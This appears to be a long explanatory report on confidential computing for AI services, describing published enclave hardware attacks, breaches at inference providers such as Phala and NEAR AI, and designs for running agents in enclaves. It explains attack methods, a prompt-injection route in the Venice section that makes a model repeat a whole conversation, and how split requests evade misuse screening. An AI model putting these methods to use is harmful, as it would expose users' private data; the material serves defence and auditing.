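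## Attacks on enclave hardware

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the protection of Intel's and AMD's enclaves. The attacks differ mainly in the access they require. Some require a few minutes of physical access to the server, to fit a device between the processor and its memory. Others require only control of the server's hypervisor or start-up software, which a cloud operator always has. In one recent attack, the host only monitors which parts of memory the enclave uses.

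### Devices on the memory bus

An enclave's encrypted data travels to the memory chips over a set of wires called the memory bus. An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, where it can record or disturb this traffic. It sees only encrypted data. But server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always looks the same:

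```
ciphertext = E(key, address, value)
```

Suppose the clinic's software records whether the current patient has an unpaid bill, always at the same memory address. An attacker watching the bus sees one of two ciphertexts but doesn't know which means "unpaid". If the attacker writes to the clinic once as a patient who owes money, the ciphertext that appears must mean "unpaid". From then on, the attacker can read that field for every patient. Long, varied text is much harder to decode this way because the same values rarely repeat.

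The key that signs attestation reports is a better target than any single patient's data. In WireTap, one of two attacks on SGX that Intel describes, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University recorded encrypted values that had few possible contents and built a dictionary to translate them. SGX signs its reports with a standard scheme called ECDSA. Each signature is a pair of numbers, *r* and *s*, which the processor computes from the report's hash *h*, the private key *d* and a fresh secret number *k*:

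```
s = (h + r × d) / k      (mod n)
d = (s × k − h) / r      (mod n)
```

The second line is the first one rearranged. Everything on its right-hand side except *k* is public, so anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can compute the private key. The signing program handles *k* in small pieces, each with few possible values, and a dictionary can decode data like this.

Battering RAM, the other attack, came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham and used an interposer that costs about $50. The interposer behaves normally at first, then silently redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports that the attack affects AMD's SEV-SNP as well as SGX. Both attacks' devices work only with DDR4, an older type of memory. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, points out that the teams therefore couldn't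 test Intel's TDX, which uses the newer DDR5.

TEE.fail closed that gap in October 2025. Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and Synkhronix built a DDR5 interposer from off-the-shelf parts for under $1,000 and used it to extract cryptographic keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP, according to The Hacker News (2025). AMD's optional "ciphertext hiding" didn't stop them, because it prevents the hypervisor from reading a VM's encrypted memory but the same ciphertext still travels between the processor and memory. According to a description included in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attack takes three minutes and requires control of the server's operating system kernel as well as physical access. Physical access alone is therefore not enough, but the server's operator has both.

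### What one stolen key can do

Suppose a dishonest operator extracts the signing key from one machine. The operator then runs an ordinary server with software that saves every prompt, and uses the key to sign a report that lists the hash the clinic expects. The report passes all five of the clinic's checks.

Each SGX machine has its own key, so in a narrow sense the theft compromises only one processor. But Keysight explains that the customer can't tell whether a report came from a stolen key, and calls this "break once, run everywhere". The clinic's data could be exposed without ever touching the machine that the attacker opened. Intel or AMD could revoke a key they knew was stolen, but a careful thief wouldn't publish it. The clinic could ask its provider for a list of the chips in its data centre and reject reports from any others. This would stop an outsider with a key from elsewhere,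 but not a provider that had broken one of its own chips.

The stolen attestation keys can also be used to compromise NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, according to SecurityWeek. Nobody attacked the GPU itself, but the patient's letter passes through the confidential VM on its way there, so if the VM is a fake, its owner can read the letter first. A genuine GPU's report doesn't prevent this, because it can't prove that the VM is genuine. In their tests, the TEE.fail researchers ran GPU work outside the protected environment and still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

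### Writes that never arrive

A team from three universities and Google disclosed DDRop in September 2026. Its interposer drops chosen writes to memory without decoding anything on the bus, and the processor later reads the old values as if they were current. Like restoring an old copy of the VM, this could make the clinic's agent pay the same refund twice.

The attack works because the encryption doesn't guarantee freshness, meaning the processor can't check whether it is reading the latest version of its data. A processor could keep a counter for every block of memory and check it on each read, but this takes extra space and time. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that the chip makers omitted this guarantee so that enclaves could cover the large memories of cloud servers.

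*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a DDR5 interposer whose parts cost $159. An attacker can install it in minutes, and it runs at the memory's full speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory bus, which made them easier to notice. The attacker also needs control of the host's software, but can do everything else remotely after one visit to the server.

The most serious results concern TDX. Intel's trusted firmware keeps page tables, which determine the physical memory that each VM can reach. When the firmware blanks a new table, DDRop drops those writes, and the table keeps entries that the attacker left there. The attacker's own VM can then reach any address on the machine. The researchers used this in two ways:

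- They switched another customer's VM into debug mode, in which the host may read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, so if attempts are independent, five of them succeed at least once about 97% of the time. Afterwards they restored the original data, and the VM continued with its attestation status unchanged.
- They overwrote the recorded hash of a VM they had launched themselves, so that a VM with a backdoor passed attestation as a trusted one.

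TDX uses logical integrity by default and offers a stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, as an option. The debug attack worked only in the default mode. The stronger mode doesn't prevent the forged hash, because the attacker is changing a VM that already uses the attacker's own key. A clinic renting a TDX machine should ask which mode the provider uses, but it can't rely on the answer to rule out a forged hash.

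### A hostile hypervisor

Several other attacks don't require physical access to the server. Most of them target AMD's SEV-SNP, which uses a list called the Reverse Map Table to check who owns each part of memory. A separate security processor on the same chip fills in the table as the server starts. If an attacker can interfere during this step, the table no longer protects any memory, including the memory where the table itself is stored.

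Researchers at ETH Zurich have found several attacks that interfere with how a chip's security processor reads or writes memory. Fabricked, disclosed in April 2026, misdirects the security processor's writes by changing the routing rules of the network that connects the parts of an AMD chip. Tom's Hardware reports that it succeeded every time and gave a malicious host full access to a VM's memory. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) makes the security processor write values chosen by the attacker. *Staleus* (2026) causes the security processor and the main processor cores to read different contents from the same memory. The hypervisor can use this mismatch to forge a VM's records, then read and change data inside a VM that has passed attestation.

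AMD fixed Fabricked, but the same group then found Mior, which uses a separate flaw. The researchers believe the security processor reads its writes back to check them, so they redirected those writes to the memory of a graphics card they controlled, which returned the correct values. Start-up finished without an error, while part of the real table stayed empty. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that in all 1,000 attempts, the researchers could then turn on debugging for a confidential VM and read and write its memory. In another test, they copied the recorded hash of a harmless VM into a malicious one.

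An attacker using Mior needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the software that starts the server), plus a device such as a graphics card. *Mior* (2026) classes the attack as software-only, and an operator whose server already has such a card wouldn't need to open the server. The team tested one chip, an AMD EPYC 9135 from the Zen 5 generation. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be vulnerable, but they had no machine with those chips whose BIOS they could change.

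StackWarp attacks a VM while it is running. A program keeps data for its unfinished subroutines on a stack in memory, including where to continue after each one, and the processor tracks the top of the stack with a pointer. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found in *StackWarp* that a hypervisor could shift this pointer inside a confidential VM without decrypting anything. The program then reads the wrong data or continues in the wrong place.

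Small errors in a computation can reveal secrets. RSA software usually computes a signature in two halves, one for each of two secret prime numbers. If one half is wrong, an attacker can use simple arithmetic on the faulty signature to find one of the primes and then the private key. Researchers used the StackWarp flaw in AMD processors to recover an RSA key from a single faulty signature. They also got past password checks and ran their own code in the VM's kernel. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that the attacker has to run code on the same processor core as the victim, through a feature called hyperthreading. Operators can switch off hyperthreading for sensitive VMs, though this slows them down.

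Skyfall, an attack from ETH Zurich and Google, reads data without changing it. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache and guesses where to find it from a short hash of the address. *SKYFALL* shows that an attacker can choose an address whose hash matches that of protected data. The processor then briefly uses the protected data by mistake, which leaks it through timing. When the hypervisor deliberately makes a VM fail to start, some of the VM's saved state stays in the cache. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key this way, although they had modified the test VM to pause while the key was in reach. They say a real attacker could instead advance the VM in small steps until the key appeared.

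### Patches as of December 2026

In July and October 2025, AMD released microcode (updatable instructions inside the processor) to patch StackWarp, which became public in January 2026. CISPA, the German research centre that found the flaw, says operators can load the patch without a restart. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the lowest microcode version that a patched chip should report. The clinic's program can check the version in the attestation report against this minimum and refuse any machine with an older version.

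Mior and Skyfall became public in mid-November 2026. AMD's security firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall date from 12 August, but the complete fixes take longer to reach a data centre. AMD planned to send server makers new platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. The server makers then have to turn it into BIOS updates, and each cloud provider has to install them. In early December, a clinic can't assume that its provider has installed them.

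Choosing Intel wouldn't avoid the problem. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD published advisories on more than 200 flaws on one day in November, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software, and that some fixes were still pending. AMD may be prominent among the recent attacks partly because one productive research group has focused on it.

### Reading prompts from memory accesses

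Even if the host can't read or change a VM's memory, it can learn which parts of memory the VM uses. *TDXRay* shows that this is enough to reconstruct prompts. Before a model can process a patient's letter, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens and replaces each with a number. This usually happens on the main processor, even if the model runs on a GPU. The leak works roughly like this:

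1. The tokeniser looks up each piece of text in a table in memory. "Chemotherapy" is in one place and "refund" in another.
2. The host can't read the table, but it can detect which small area the program has just used, for example from changes in the shared cache.
3. Tokenisers for open models are public, so the host can work out which words lead to which areas.
4. The order of the accesses gives the order of the words.

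The attack in the same paper also uses memory accesses from the next stage, in which the model looks up a list of values for each number. The clinic could split the text on its own computer and send only the numbers, but this would remove only part of the leak unless the second lookup took place on the GPU.

The standard remedy is to write programs whose memory accesses don't depend on the secret. A tokeniser could read the entire table for every word, so that all lookups appear the same from outside. This is slower, but the table is tiny compared with the model. The clinic can't make this change on a hosted service, so it would have to ask whether the provider has made it. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) recommends this approach to software developers and says the research reveals no new flaw in AMD's products.

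### What the chip makers promise

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model, the published list of attackers the product is meant to resist. AMD also places many side channels (indirect clues such as timing or cache use) outside the threat model. It gave this answer in *SNPeek*, about a toolkit of the same name for measuring such leaks on AMD chips, and in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, about leaks from the controls that divide cache and memory bandwidth.

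De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers. An insider could fit an interposer, someone could add one while the server is in transit, or a government could compel access. The Mior researchers argue that AMD has promised to resist attacks like theirs, which modify the BIOS, because its threat model explicitly treats the BIOS as untrusted.

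AMD's exclusion of physical attacks is consistent and reasonable, but customers buy the product to keep out an operator who has physical access to the machine. The exclusion also matters more than it used to, because an attack can now be carried out with $159 in parts and no specialised laboratory. A company can still choose to defend against attacks it excludes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access. AMD released fixes for it in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence, while still calling it out of scope.

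### Who is still kept out

A curious employee of the cloud company who uses ordinary administrator's tools and doesn't attack the hardware sees only encrypted memory. On an ordinary server, the same employee could read the clinic's prompts with a standard command. The encryption therefore probably protects against the most common kind of snooping.

A remote intruder who has taken over the hypervisor is in a stronger position and can watch memory accesses even on a fully patched machine. The known software attacks should fail on such a machine, but new flaws have appeared every few months. SecurityWeek considers a StackWarp attack in the wild unlikely, but says rogue employees or sophisticated intruders could attempt one. For the clinic, installing patches quickly matters more against this kind of intruder than the choice of chip.

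A malicious host can delay the patches, change the BIOS and send a technician to the server. It can also forge reports for many customers after breaking one machine. The enclave makes cheating harder and means more people could reveal it, but can't reliably prevent it. A state with access to the building can do the same, and may be able to forbid the operator from warning anyone. A clinic that has to keep its patients' letters from either attacker needs to run the model on its own premises.

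| Attacker | What they control | Does the enclave keep them out? |
|---|---|---|
| **Curious employee** | Ordinary administrator's tools | Yes |
| **Remote intruder** | The hypervisor, and perhaps the BIOS | Mostly, on patched machines, but memory accesses can reveal text |
| **Malicious host** | All the host's software, the patch schedule and the hardware | No, though cheating takes effort and risks exposure |
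| **State with access to the building** | Whatever the host controls, with legal power over its staff | No |

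## Confidential inference services and their failures

A confidential inference service sells access to a large hosted model that runs inside an enclave to keep the provider from reading customers' prompts. The clinic could buy such a service instead of renting a confidential VM and installing a model itself. In 2026 attackers broke into two companies that sell these services. They got in through ordinary software, both around and inside the enclave, rather than through the chips.

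### The route of a prompt

Miller, who also audits these services as a volunteer, describes the parts that a prompt passes through. A question about Maria Lopez's double charge would travel like this:

1. The clinic's program asks for an attestation report and checks it. It looks up the expected hash in a public log, where the provider lists every version of its software.
2. The program encrypts the question so that only the enclave can read it, and supplies a key for encrypting the answer.
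3. A gateway, such as an app or a reseller, may pass the question on. It can't read the encrypted text, but it handles everything that travels outside the encryption.
4. Inside the enclave, a proxy decrypts the question and hands it to the model server, the program that runs the model on the GPU.
5. The proxy encrypts the answer with the clinic's key and sends it back.
6. The public log keeps its entries, so an auditor can still find out next year which software ran today.

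With attestation alone, a provider could write a special version of its software that saves the clinic's prompts, run it in a genuine enclave and tell the clinic that its hash belongs to the latest update. If the clinic's program accepts only versions in the public log, the provider has to publish the special version there, where everyone can see it.

The provider also mustn't be able to change old entries quietly. Logs usually prevent this with a tree of hashes. For four software versions, *a* to *d*, it looks like this:

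```
left  = H(H(a) || H(b))
right = H(H(c) || H(d))
root  = H(left || right)
```

To prove that *c* is in the log, the provider sends the clinic H(d) and *left*. The clinic's program hashes *c*, uses the two values to compute the root, and compares the result with the published root. Changing any entry would change the root. The proof stays short as the log grows, needing only 20 hashes for a million versions. The clinic and the auditors have to compare roots, because a dishonest provider could keep one log for the clinic and another for everyone else.

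### Services from the larger companies

Apple, Google and Meta all run confidential inference in production, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. The other large companies have got less far, and outsiders can check much more at some of them than at others:

| Service | Status in early December 2026 | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| **Apple Private Cloud Compute** | In use | The software of every production version |
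| **Google Private AI Compute** | In use | Little, without relying on Google |
| **Meta's service for WhatsApp** | In use | An outside audit and a log of authorised servers |
| **Anthropic's trusted VMs** | Published design | The design |
| **Cohere Model Vault** | In use, with enclaves since September 2026 | Attestation reports, if they are customers |
| **OpenAI Private Inference** | Limited test since November 2026 | Attestation, if they are in the test |

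Apple's service handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple publishes the service's software images in a log, and its devices won't send data to a server whose software isn't listed there. Researchers can run the same software on a Mac to look for flaws. However, Apple designs the chips, writes the software and operates the service, so a customer who distrusts Apple has no second company to rely on.

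*OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for ordinary enclave hardware, calls the security and privacy assurances of Google's service difficult to verify. This means that outsiders have less evidence about Google's service, not that it is weaker than Apple's.

Anthropic described its design for confidential inference in a report with the security company Pattern Labs. A trusted virtual machine would decrypt the prompt close to the chips that run the model, so the text would stay encrypted elsewhere in the data centre. The design would also make the model's weights harder to steal, which gives Anthropic a reason to build it even if no customer asks for it. But the clinic can't verify its protection from a design alone, and its prompts to Claude still go through Anthropic's ordinary service.

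Cohere, a Canadian AI company, already sold Model Vault, a service that runs its models separately for each customer. Kerner reports that the version with enclaves went live on 16 September at no extra charge. It combines an Intel or AMD confidential VM with NVIDIA GPUs. Cohere registers the expected hashes with Intel, whose verification service compares them with those of each VM as it starts. This is better than Cohere approving its own machines, but Cohere still chooses the hashes. At launch it had not yet published the code behind them, though it planned to.

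Cohere also says that every answer comes with an attestation report. Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only when the VM starts. The timing matters to the clinic because it has already sent its question by the time a report arrives with the answer.

OpenAI announced its service at a conference in September and began testing it with a small group of business customers in November. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, says that OpenAI is adding confidential computing capacity but has set no date for general release. If the service works as OpenAI describes, customers will be able to use the company's strongest models in enclaves they can check. This would remove a large disadvantage of confidential inference, since the smaller providers mostly offer open models, but the clinic can't plan around it yet.

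### Screening prompts that nobody may read

Model companies have a reason to look at prompts, because some customers use models to plan attacks. A provider could run a program inside the enclave, next to the model, that screens for misuse and refuses dangerous requests. This works when a request is dangerous by itself. But an attacker can split a plan into many harmless-looking questions or spread it over several accounts, and a program that keeps no record of earlier questions won't detect it.

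Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applies to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The rule lets investigators read the whole exchange, which confidential inference is meant to prevent.

OpenAI's alternative is called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains how it would treat the clinic's prompts:

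1. The prompts and answers stay on machines the clinic controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the clinic holds.
2. An automated system examines related exchanges together and looks for patterns of misuse.
3. If it finds one, the clinic receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act. The clinic can investigate in its own records, and can show OpenAI the relevant prompts if it wants to appeal.

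The one exception is images that OpenAI's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these images and has people review them because US law requires it to report such material.

The fourth step could be difficult for an innocent customer. Suppose a doctor at the clinic asks a series of questions about a dangerous infection while treating a patient, and the system flags them. OpenAI can't see why the doctor asked, so the clinic has to accept whatever OpenAI decides or hand over the prompts it wanted to keep private. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details, including on how it would handle false alarms.

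CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who considers the approach feasible but sees the difficult part as verifying that the system reveals so little. He also points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. The software has to process decrypted prompts to find a pattern. OpenAI promises that its staff can't see them, but it didn't say in its August preview whether the screening runs in an enclave.

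Even a very short signal can carry a secret if the provider controls what it means. Suppose there are 16 types of activity and 4 levels of severity. Each signal then has 64 possible values, or 6 bits:

```
log2(16 × 4) = 6 bits
```

That is far too little to hold a patient's letter, but a dishonest provider could rewrite the screening program so that each value stood for one of 64 diagnoses. The clinic would therefore want attestation for both the screening program and the model server, and someone to read the code of both.

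Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that safety and privacy needn't be a trade-off, because enclaves and encryption can guarantee how a safety system uses data. This is persuasive for automatic screening, but less so for the investigation afterwards, where a person may need to read what the customer wrote. Anthropic has meanwhile moved closer to OpenAI's position. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* reports that Anthropic has opened a beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which monitors for misuse while companies keep their own data. Both systems require the clinic to store and guard another copy of its prompts.

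### The WhatsApp audit

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. A hosted model has to read a conversation to summarise it, so Meta built a service that runs the model in AMD enclaves with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Before launch, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports 28 issues, eight of them high severity.

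One of the most instructive concerned a configuration file. The enclave's hash covered its software, but the system loaded this file after taking the hash. A malicious employee at Meta could have used it like this:

1. The employee adds a line to the file that sets LD_PRELOAD, a Linux setting that makes programs load an extra piece of code when they start.
2. The enclave starts, and the processor records the correct hash of the correct software.
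3. The software reads the file and loads the employee's code, which could send every message to another server.
4. A user's phone checks the attestation report and finds nothing wrong.

Meta now allows only harmless characters in these settings and explicitly checks for dangerous settings such as LD_PRELOAD. Trail of Bits concludes more broadly that an enclave must treat any data not included in its hash as hostile. The firm found the same problem in the tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. A hostile hypervisor could have used them to add a fake device with access to the enclave's memory.

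WhatsApp's attestation reports also had neither a fresh random number nor a timestamp. An attacker who broke into one enclave once could have copied its report and connection keys, then run a fake server that phones would have accepted indefinitely. Meta fixed this by putting a random number from the phone's connection into each report, so a copied report fails on the next connection.

The auditors also found that WhatsApp was reading the AMD patch level from the attestation report, where old firmware under an attacker's control could misstate it. The clinic could easily make the same mistake when it checks whether its provider has installed AMD's patches. Meta now reads the patch level from a certificate that AMD signs and the firmware can't forge.

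Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly before launch. It left eight minor ones unfixed and published its reasons. It also restricted which processors the service trusts and now records the identities of authorised servers in outside logs, which makes stolen signing keys harder to use.

The audit is good evidence about Meta's service, and Trail of Bits also draws a broader conclusion from it. The firm says the flaws came from how Meta built and deployed the system, not from the idea of an enclave, and that other companies are likely to repeat them.

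### Phala's missing ownership check

Phala rents confidential VMs and sells access to models that run in them. A customer can give each VM a pre-launch script, which runs with full administrator rights inside the enclave before the customer's programs start. The script can read the customer's decrypted secrets, which would include the clinic's payment key.

On 31 May 2026 an attacker began to replace other customers' scripts. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes how:

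1. The attacker collected the ID numbers of VMs from a public list and from other open sources. Public attestation data also contains these numbers.
2. The attacker sent Phala's control interface a new script for each VM. The interface checked that the VM existed but not that the attacker owned it.
3. Phala's system saved the script and restarted the VM to apply it.
4. The script copied the secrets to the attacker's server. The VM then started normally, so its owner saw nothing unusual.

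The attacker reached about 100 VMs, deliberately keeping to a slow three to five requests a minute. Phala learned of the attack from a customer, and the fix came 17 hours after the first confirmed change. It took about one line of code in each affected part of the interface. An AI coding assistant had helped write the faulty code, which passed every test because none checked what happened when an unauthorized person used it. Trail of Bits recommends this kind of test, in which developers make components misbehave on purpose.

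Phala says that the attack didn't affect the enclave hardware or the attestation chain. That is accurate, but customers' secrets still leaked through a script that the enclave ran as instructed. The failure was in the control interface, which sat outside the enclave and could change what ran inside it.

Attestation could have exposed the change if the script was part of the measured software, because a new script would have produced a new hash. A client that compared the new hash with the old one could have stopped sending data, but by then the script had already taken the stored secrets. To protect those, the key server would have had to withhold them from a VM with an unapproved hash. Phala offers two ways of managing keys, and VMs that used the one based on rules on a public blockchain were not affected, because changes to them took a route that the attacker couldn't use.

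An egress allowlist inside the VM would also have helped, since the script had to reach an unfamiliar server. Phala lists outgoing firewall rules among its longer-term plans. Until then, the clinic could set up its own rules or keep the payment key in a broker elsewhere.

### A server in bypass mode

Phala's second breach became known in November, when strangers were found to have secrets that HD Moore had planted in his test prompts. According to Phala's account, which ENTER.CO summarises, an attacker had taken over a server that answered requests for a DeepSeek model. The requests came through the marketplace OpenRouter on 21 and 22 October, and the exposure may have lasted until 8 November. The attacker also obtained application credentials from the affected VMs.

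Miller adds that the server was running in a developer bypass mode. Developers use such modes to skip some security checks during testing and are supposed to switch them off before customers use the software. The attacker also needed access to Phala's network and got it through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. Miller concludes that a properly used enclave should have stopped the attack. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that Phala's production traffic was going through software in a bypass mode.

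Before the breach, Phala's *Private Inference* advertised a signed receipt and an attested session with every response, and named OpenRouter as a customer. The breach should have been the easiest of the year's failures to detect. If the bypass mode showed up in the attestation report, or left the server without a valid report, a client that checked before sending prompts would have refused to connect. At least one client evidently sent prompts anyway. It's unclear whether OpenRouter checked, and the people whose prompts it forwarded couldn't check themselves because their connections ended at OpenRouter.

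Phala lost most of its traffic in this business because of the breach. OpenRouter had been sending it between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day and sent none after 11 November. Miller notes that providers with enclaves carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic and still appear among the few that the campaign caught. The case suggests that the clinic shouldn't treat the word "confidential" as a sign of good security elsewhere in a company, though one company in such a small sample can't show that enclaves make a service less safe.

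### The open control route at NEAR AI

NEAR AI runs open models with SGLang, a widely used open-source model server. In early November, an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to run code inside one server's enclave, although the enclave itself worked as its makers promise.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that on 8 November an attacker could have watched customers' requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. From there the attacker reached other systems and downloaded account details of about 100 users. The attacker also got into 18 agents on an older system outside the enclaves and took their chat histories, settings and logs. Two customers' access keys were in logs that the attacker could read. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone opened stored conversations or files in its chat product. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user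 account details in security breach* (2026) adds that the company paused its cloud service during the investigation.

NEAR AI put the cause down to SGLang. It wrote that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment", which is correct. Miller's account puts more of the responsibility on NEAR AI:

1. SGLang has a control route for loading new weights into a running model. The route turns the data it receives into running code, so operators are meant to protect it with an administrator's password.
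2. NEAR AI's configuration never set the password. Anything that could reach the route could use it.
3. Only NEAR AI's own proxy stood between the route and the internet. The proxy had a bug that let an outside request through.

Miller also dates the attack to between 6 and 8 November, so the attacker may have had longer than the single day NEAR AI mentions. The two accounts are consistent about SGLang's flaw, but a clinic that read only the company's report would think NEAR AI had been unlucky in its choice of software and wouldn't learn that a password could have blocked this route.

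The clinic could not have detected the attack through attestation, because the published software and configuration had the weakness from the start and the attacker's code arrived later as data. Even after correctly checking an accurate report, the clinic would have sent its patients' data to a server that an attacker was watching.

One benefit of publishing the configuration was that Miller could look up the missing password in NEAR AI's public files, which he couldn't have done with a closed service. NEAR AI has fixed the flaw on all its servers, reported it to SGLang's developers and says it will now examine the inference software as strictly as the enclave.

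### Venice's replaceable key

Venice advertises end-to-end encryption and resells access to models that run in other companies' enclaves. Its server is the gateway between the customer and the enclave. In November 2026, a security researcher known as KTibow reported that this gateway could read the models' answers.

The enclave has to know which key to use for the answer. In the format that Venice uses, which NEAR AI designed, this key travels beside the encrypted question:

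```
Readable by the gateway:   key for the answer
Encrypted to the enclave:  the question
```

Miller explains that Venice's server rewrites that line on every request. An insider at Venice, or an intruder on its server, could replace the customer's key with their own, and the enclave would then encrypt the answer so that only the attacker could read it. KTibow adds that Venice or Phala could also use prompt injection, inserting an instruction to repeat everything said so far. The answer would then contain the whole conversation, so encrypting the question would not have protected it.

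Here the faulty link is the message format. Attestation would show a genuine enclave with the expected software, because the enclave does exactly what the format requires. It has no way to tell whose key it received. A safer format would seal the key and the whole conversation together:

```
Encrypted to the enclave:  key for the answer + the whole conversation
```

The gateway could still replace this package with its own, but it would only get an answer to its own question. The clinic's program would also need to encrypt the package in a way that lets the enclave detect any change to it.

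Unlike the events at Phala and NEAR AI, this is a weakness someone found, with no known theft. It still undermines Venice's promise, since end-to-end encryption is meant to free customers from having to trust the company in the middle. Venice's own documentation describes how its server handles the line, so anyone who read it could have seen the weakness.

### Who reads the published code?

Volunteers had reviewed Venice's code four times since March and missed the problem. Miller did one of those reviews, and Juraj Bednar, who had built a program to encrypt requests to Venice, did two. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, came closer to finding that service's problem. It has reviewed every software image that NEAR AI has released since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control routes had no password, and in September it noted that only the proxy protected them.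 It missed the route that could run code and the bug in the proxy, both of which the attacker needed.

These people had the right method. They collected the attestation evidence and looked for anything the provider or its host could change without changing the hash. But that search wouldn't find a bug in the published code, and Miller describes the checking as unsystematic. NEAR AI and Phala build on dstack, open-source software for running programs in confidential VMs, and Venice's encryption depends on it too. Apart from one audit of dstack in 2025, no professional firm has audited this software. Miller knows of no private inference provider that pays outsiders for reporting flaws in it.

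The WhatsApp audit suggests that paying for a review before launch is worthwhile, though it can't show how many flaws the auditors missed. Auditors can match the code they read to the hash of the running program only if every build of the same source produces an identical file. Even a date that the build process writes into the file can change the hash. Trail of Bits says that Meta has made progress on reproducible builds but that complete reproducibility is still difficult.

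Updates make this harder because an audit applies to only one version, and NEAR AI released dozens between July and November. Providers need to release patches quickly, since both chips and model servers keep turning out to have flaws, but each patch gives the enclave a new hash that nobody outside the company has reviewed. If the clinic's program accepts every version in the public log, it accepts new mistakes along with the fixes. If it waits for a review, it may be unable to use the service, or may stay on a version that attackers already know how to break.

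A clinic without its own security staff will probably have to accept new versions automatically, so it should choose a provider that has outside auditors review changes to the proxy, the model server and the control interface. It should also ask for the date and hash of the last version the auditors reviewed, and compare that hash with the one in the current attestation report.

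## Running a whole agent inside an enclave

A confidential inference service protects only the model's part. The harness, which writes every prompt and receives every answer, runs somewhere else. If the clinic runs the harness on an ordinary rented cloud server, the server's operator can read Maria Lopez's letter before the harness encrypts it. The operator can also read login tokens and the agent's saved memory.

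Forough and colleagues found that research on enclaves for AI is strongest on single model calls, and that little of it applies to an agent's memory or its interactions with other agents. Several research systems therefore run the whole agent inside one or more enclaves.

### What still crosses the boundary

Suppose a cloud company runs the clinic's agent in a confidential VM with a confidential GPU. The harness, the model, the payment key and the program that checks tool calls are all inside. To deal with a double charge, the agent still has to send data out:

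| What leaves the enclave | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| **Query to the patient database** | Whoever runs the database |
| **Refund request** | The payment service |
| **Reply to the patient** | The mail companies that carry it |
| **Saved memory on disk** | Nobody else, if the enclave encrypts it |
| **Timing, size and destination of each message** | The operator |

It is easy to leave an agent's memory outside the enclave by accident. Many agents keep their notes in a vector store, a database that turns each text into a list of numbers so that the agent can find passages with a similar meaning. Forough and colleagues found no deployed confidential-computing framework that protected a vector store. A clinic could run its agent in an enclave and still keep a year of patients' questions in an ordinary database outside it.

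### Many agents in one virtual machine

The simplest design gives each agent its own confidential VM. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured startup time of about 18 seconds per VM. AMD's technology allows only about 500 of these VMs on a server, so a company that ran three agents for each of 1,000 clinics would need at least six servers, even if most agents were idle.

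The start-up time hardly matters for an agent that runs all day, but it matters when agents start other agents for small jobs. In a simulation of 10,000 agents on 64 servers, half the requests waited at least 1.8 seconds for their agent, and the slowest 1% waited more than 38 seconds. With containers, the slowest 1% waited at least about 1.7 seconds.

The researchers' own system, Omega, puts many agents into one confidential VM. AMD's processors can divide such a VM into privilege levels, and software at one level can't read memory reserved for a more privileged one:

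| Level | What runs there |
|---|---|
| **0, the most privileged** | A small monitor that sets the limits and records what loads |
| **1** | The platform, which handles storage, the network and the GPU, and the orchestrator, which starts agents and checks their calls |
| **2** | The agents and the model service |

Each agent has its own area of memory and no direct network access. A refund would go like this:

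1. The clinic checks the platform's attestation report and agrees on an encryption key with it.
2. The clinic sends the patient's message, along with rules for the task.
3. The orchestrator fetches the agent's code, the model and any adapter, hashes each one and starts the agent. (An adapter is a small set of extra weights that tunes a general model for one job.)
4. The agent passes its prompt to the model service through shared memory, and the model runs on a confidential GPU.
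5. The agent requests the refund. The orchestrator checks the request against the rules and either forwards it or returns an error.
6. The clinic receives the answer, a log of what the agent did, and a report that covers the code, model, adapter, rules and result.

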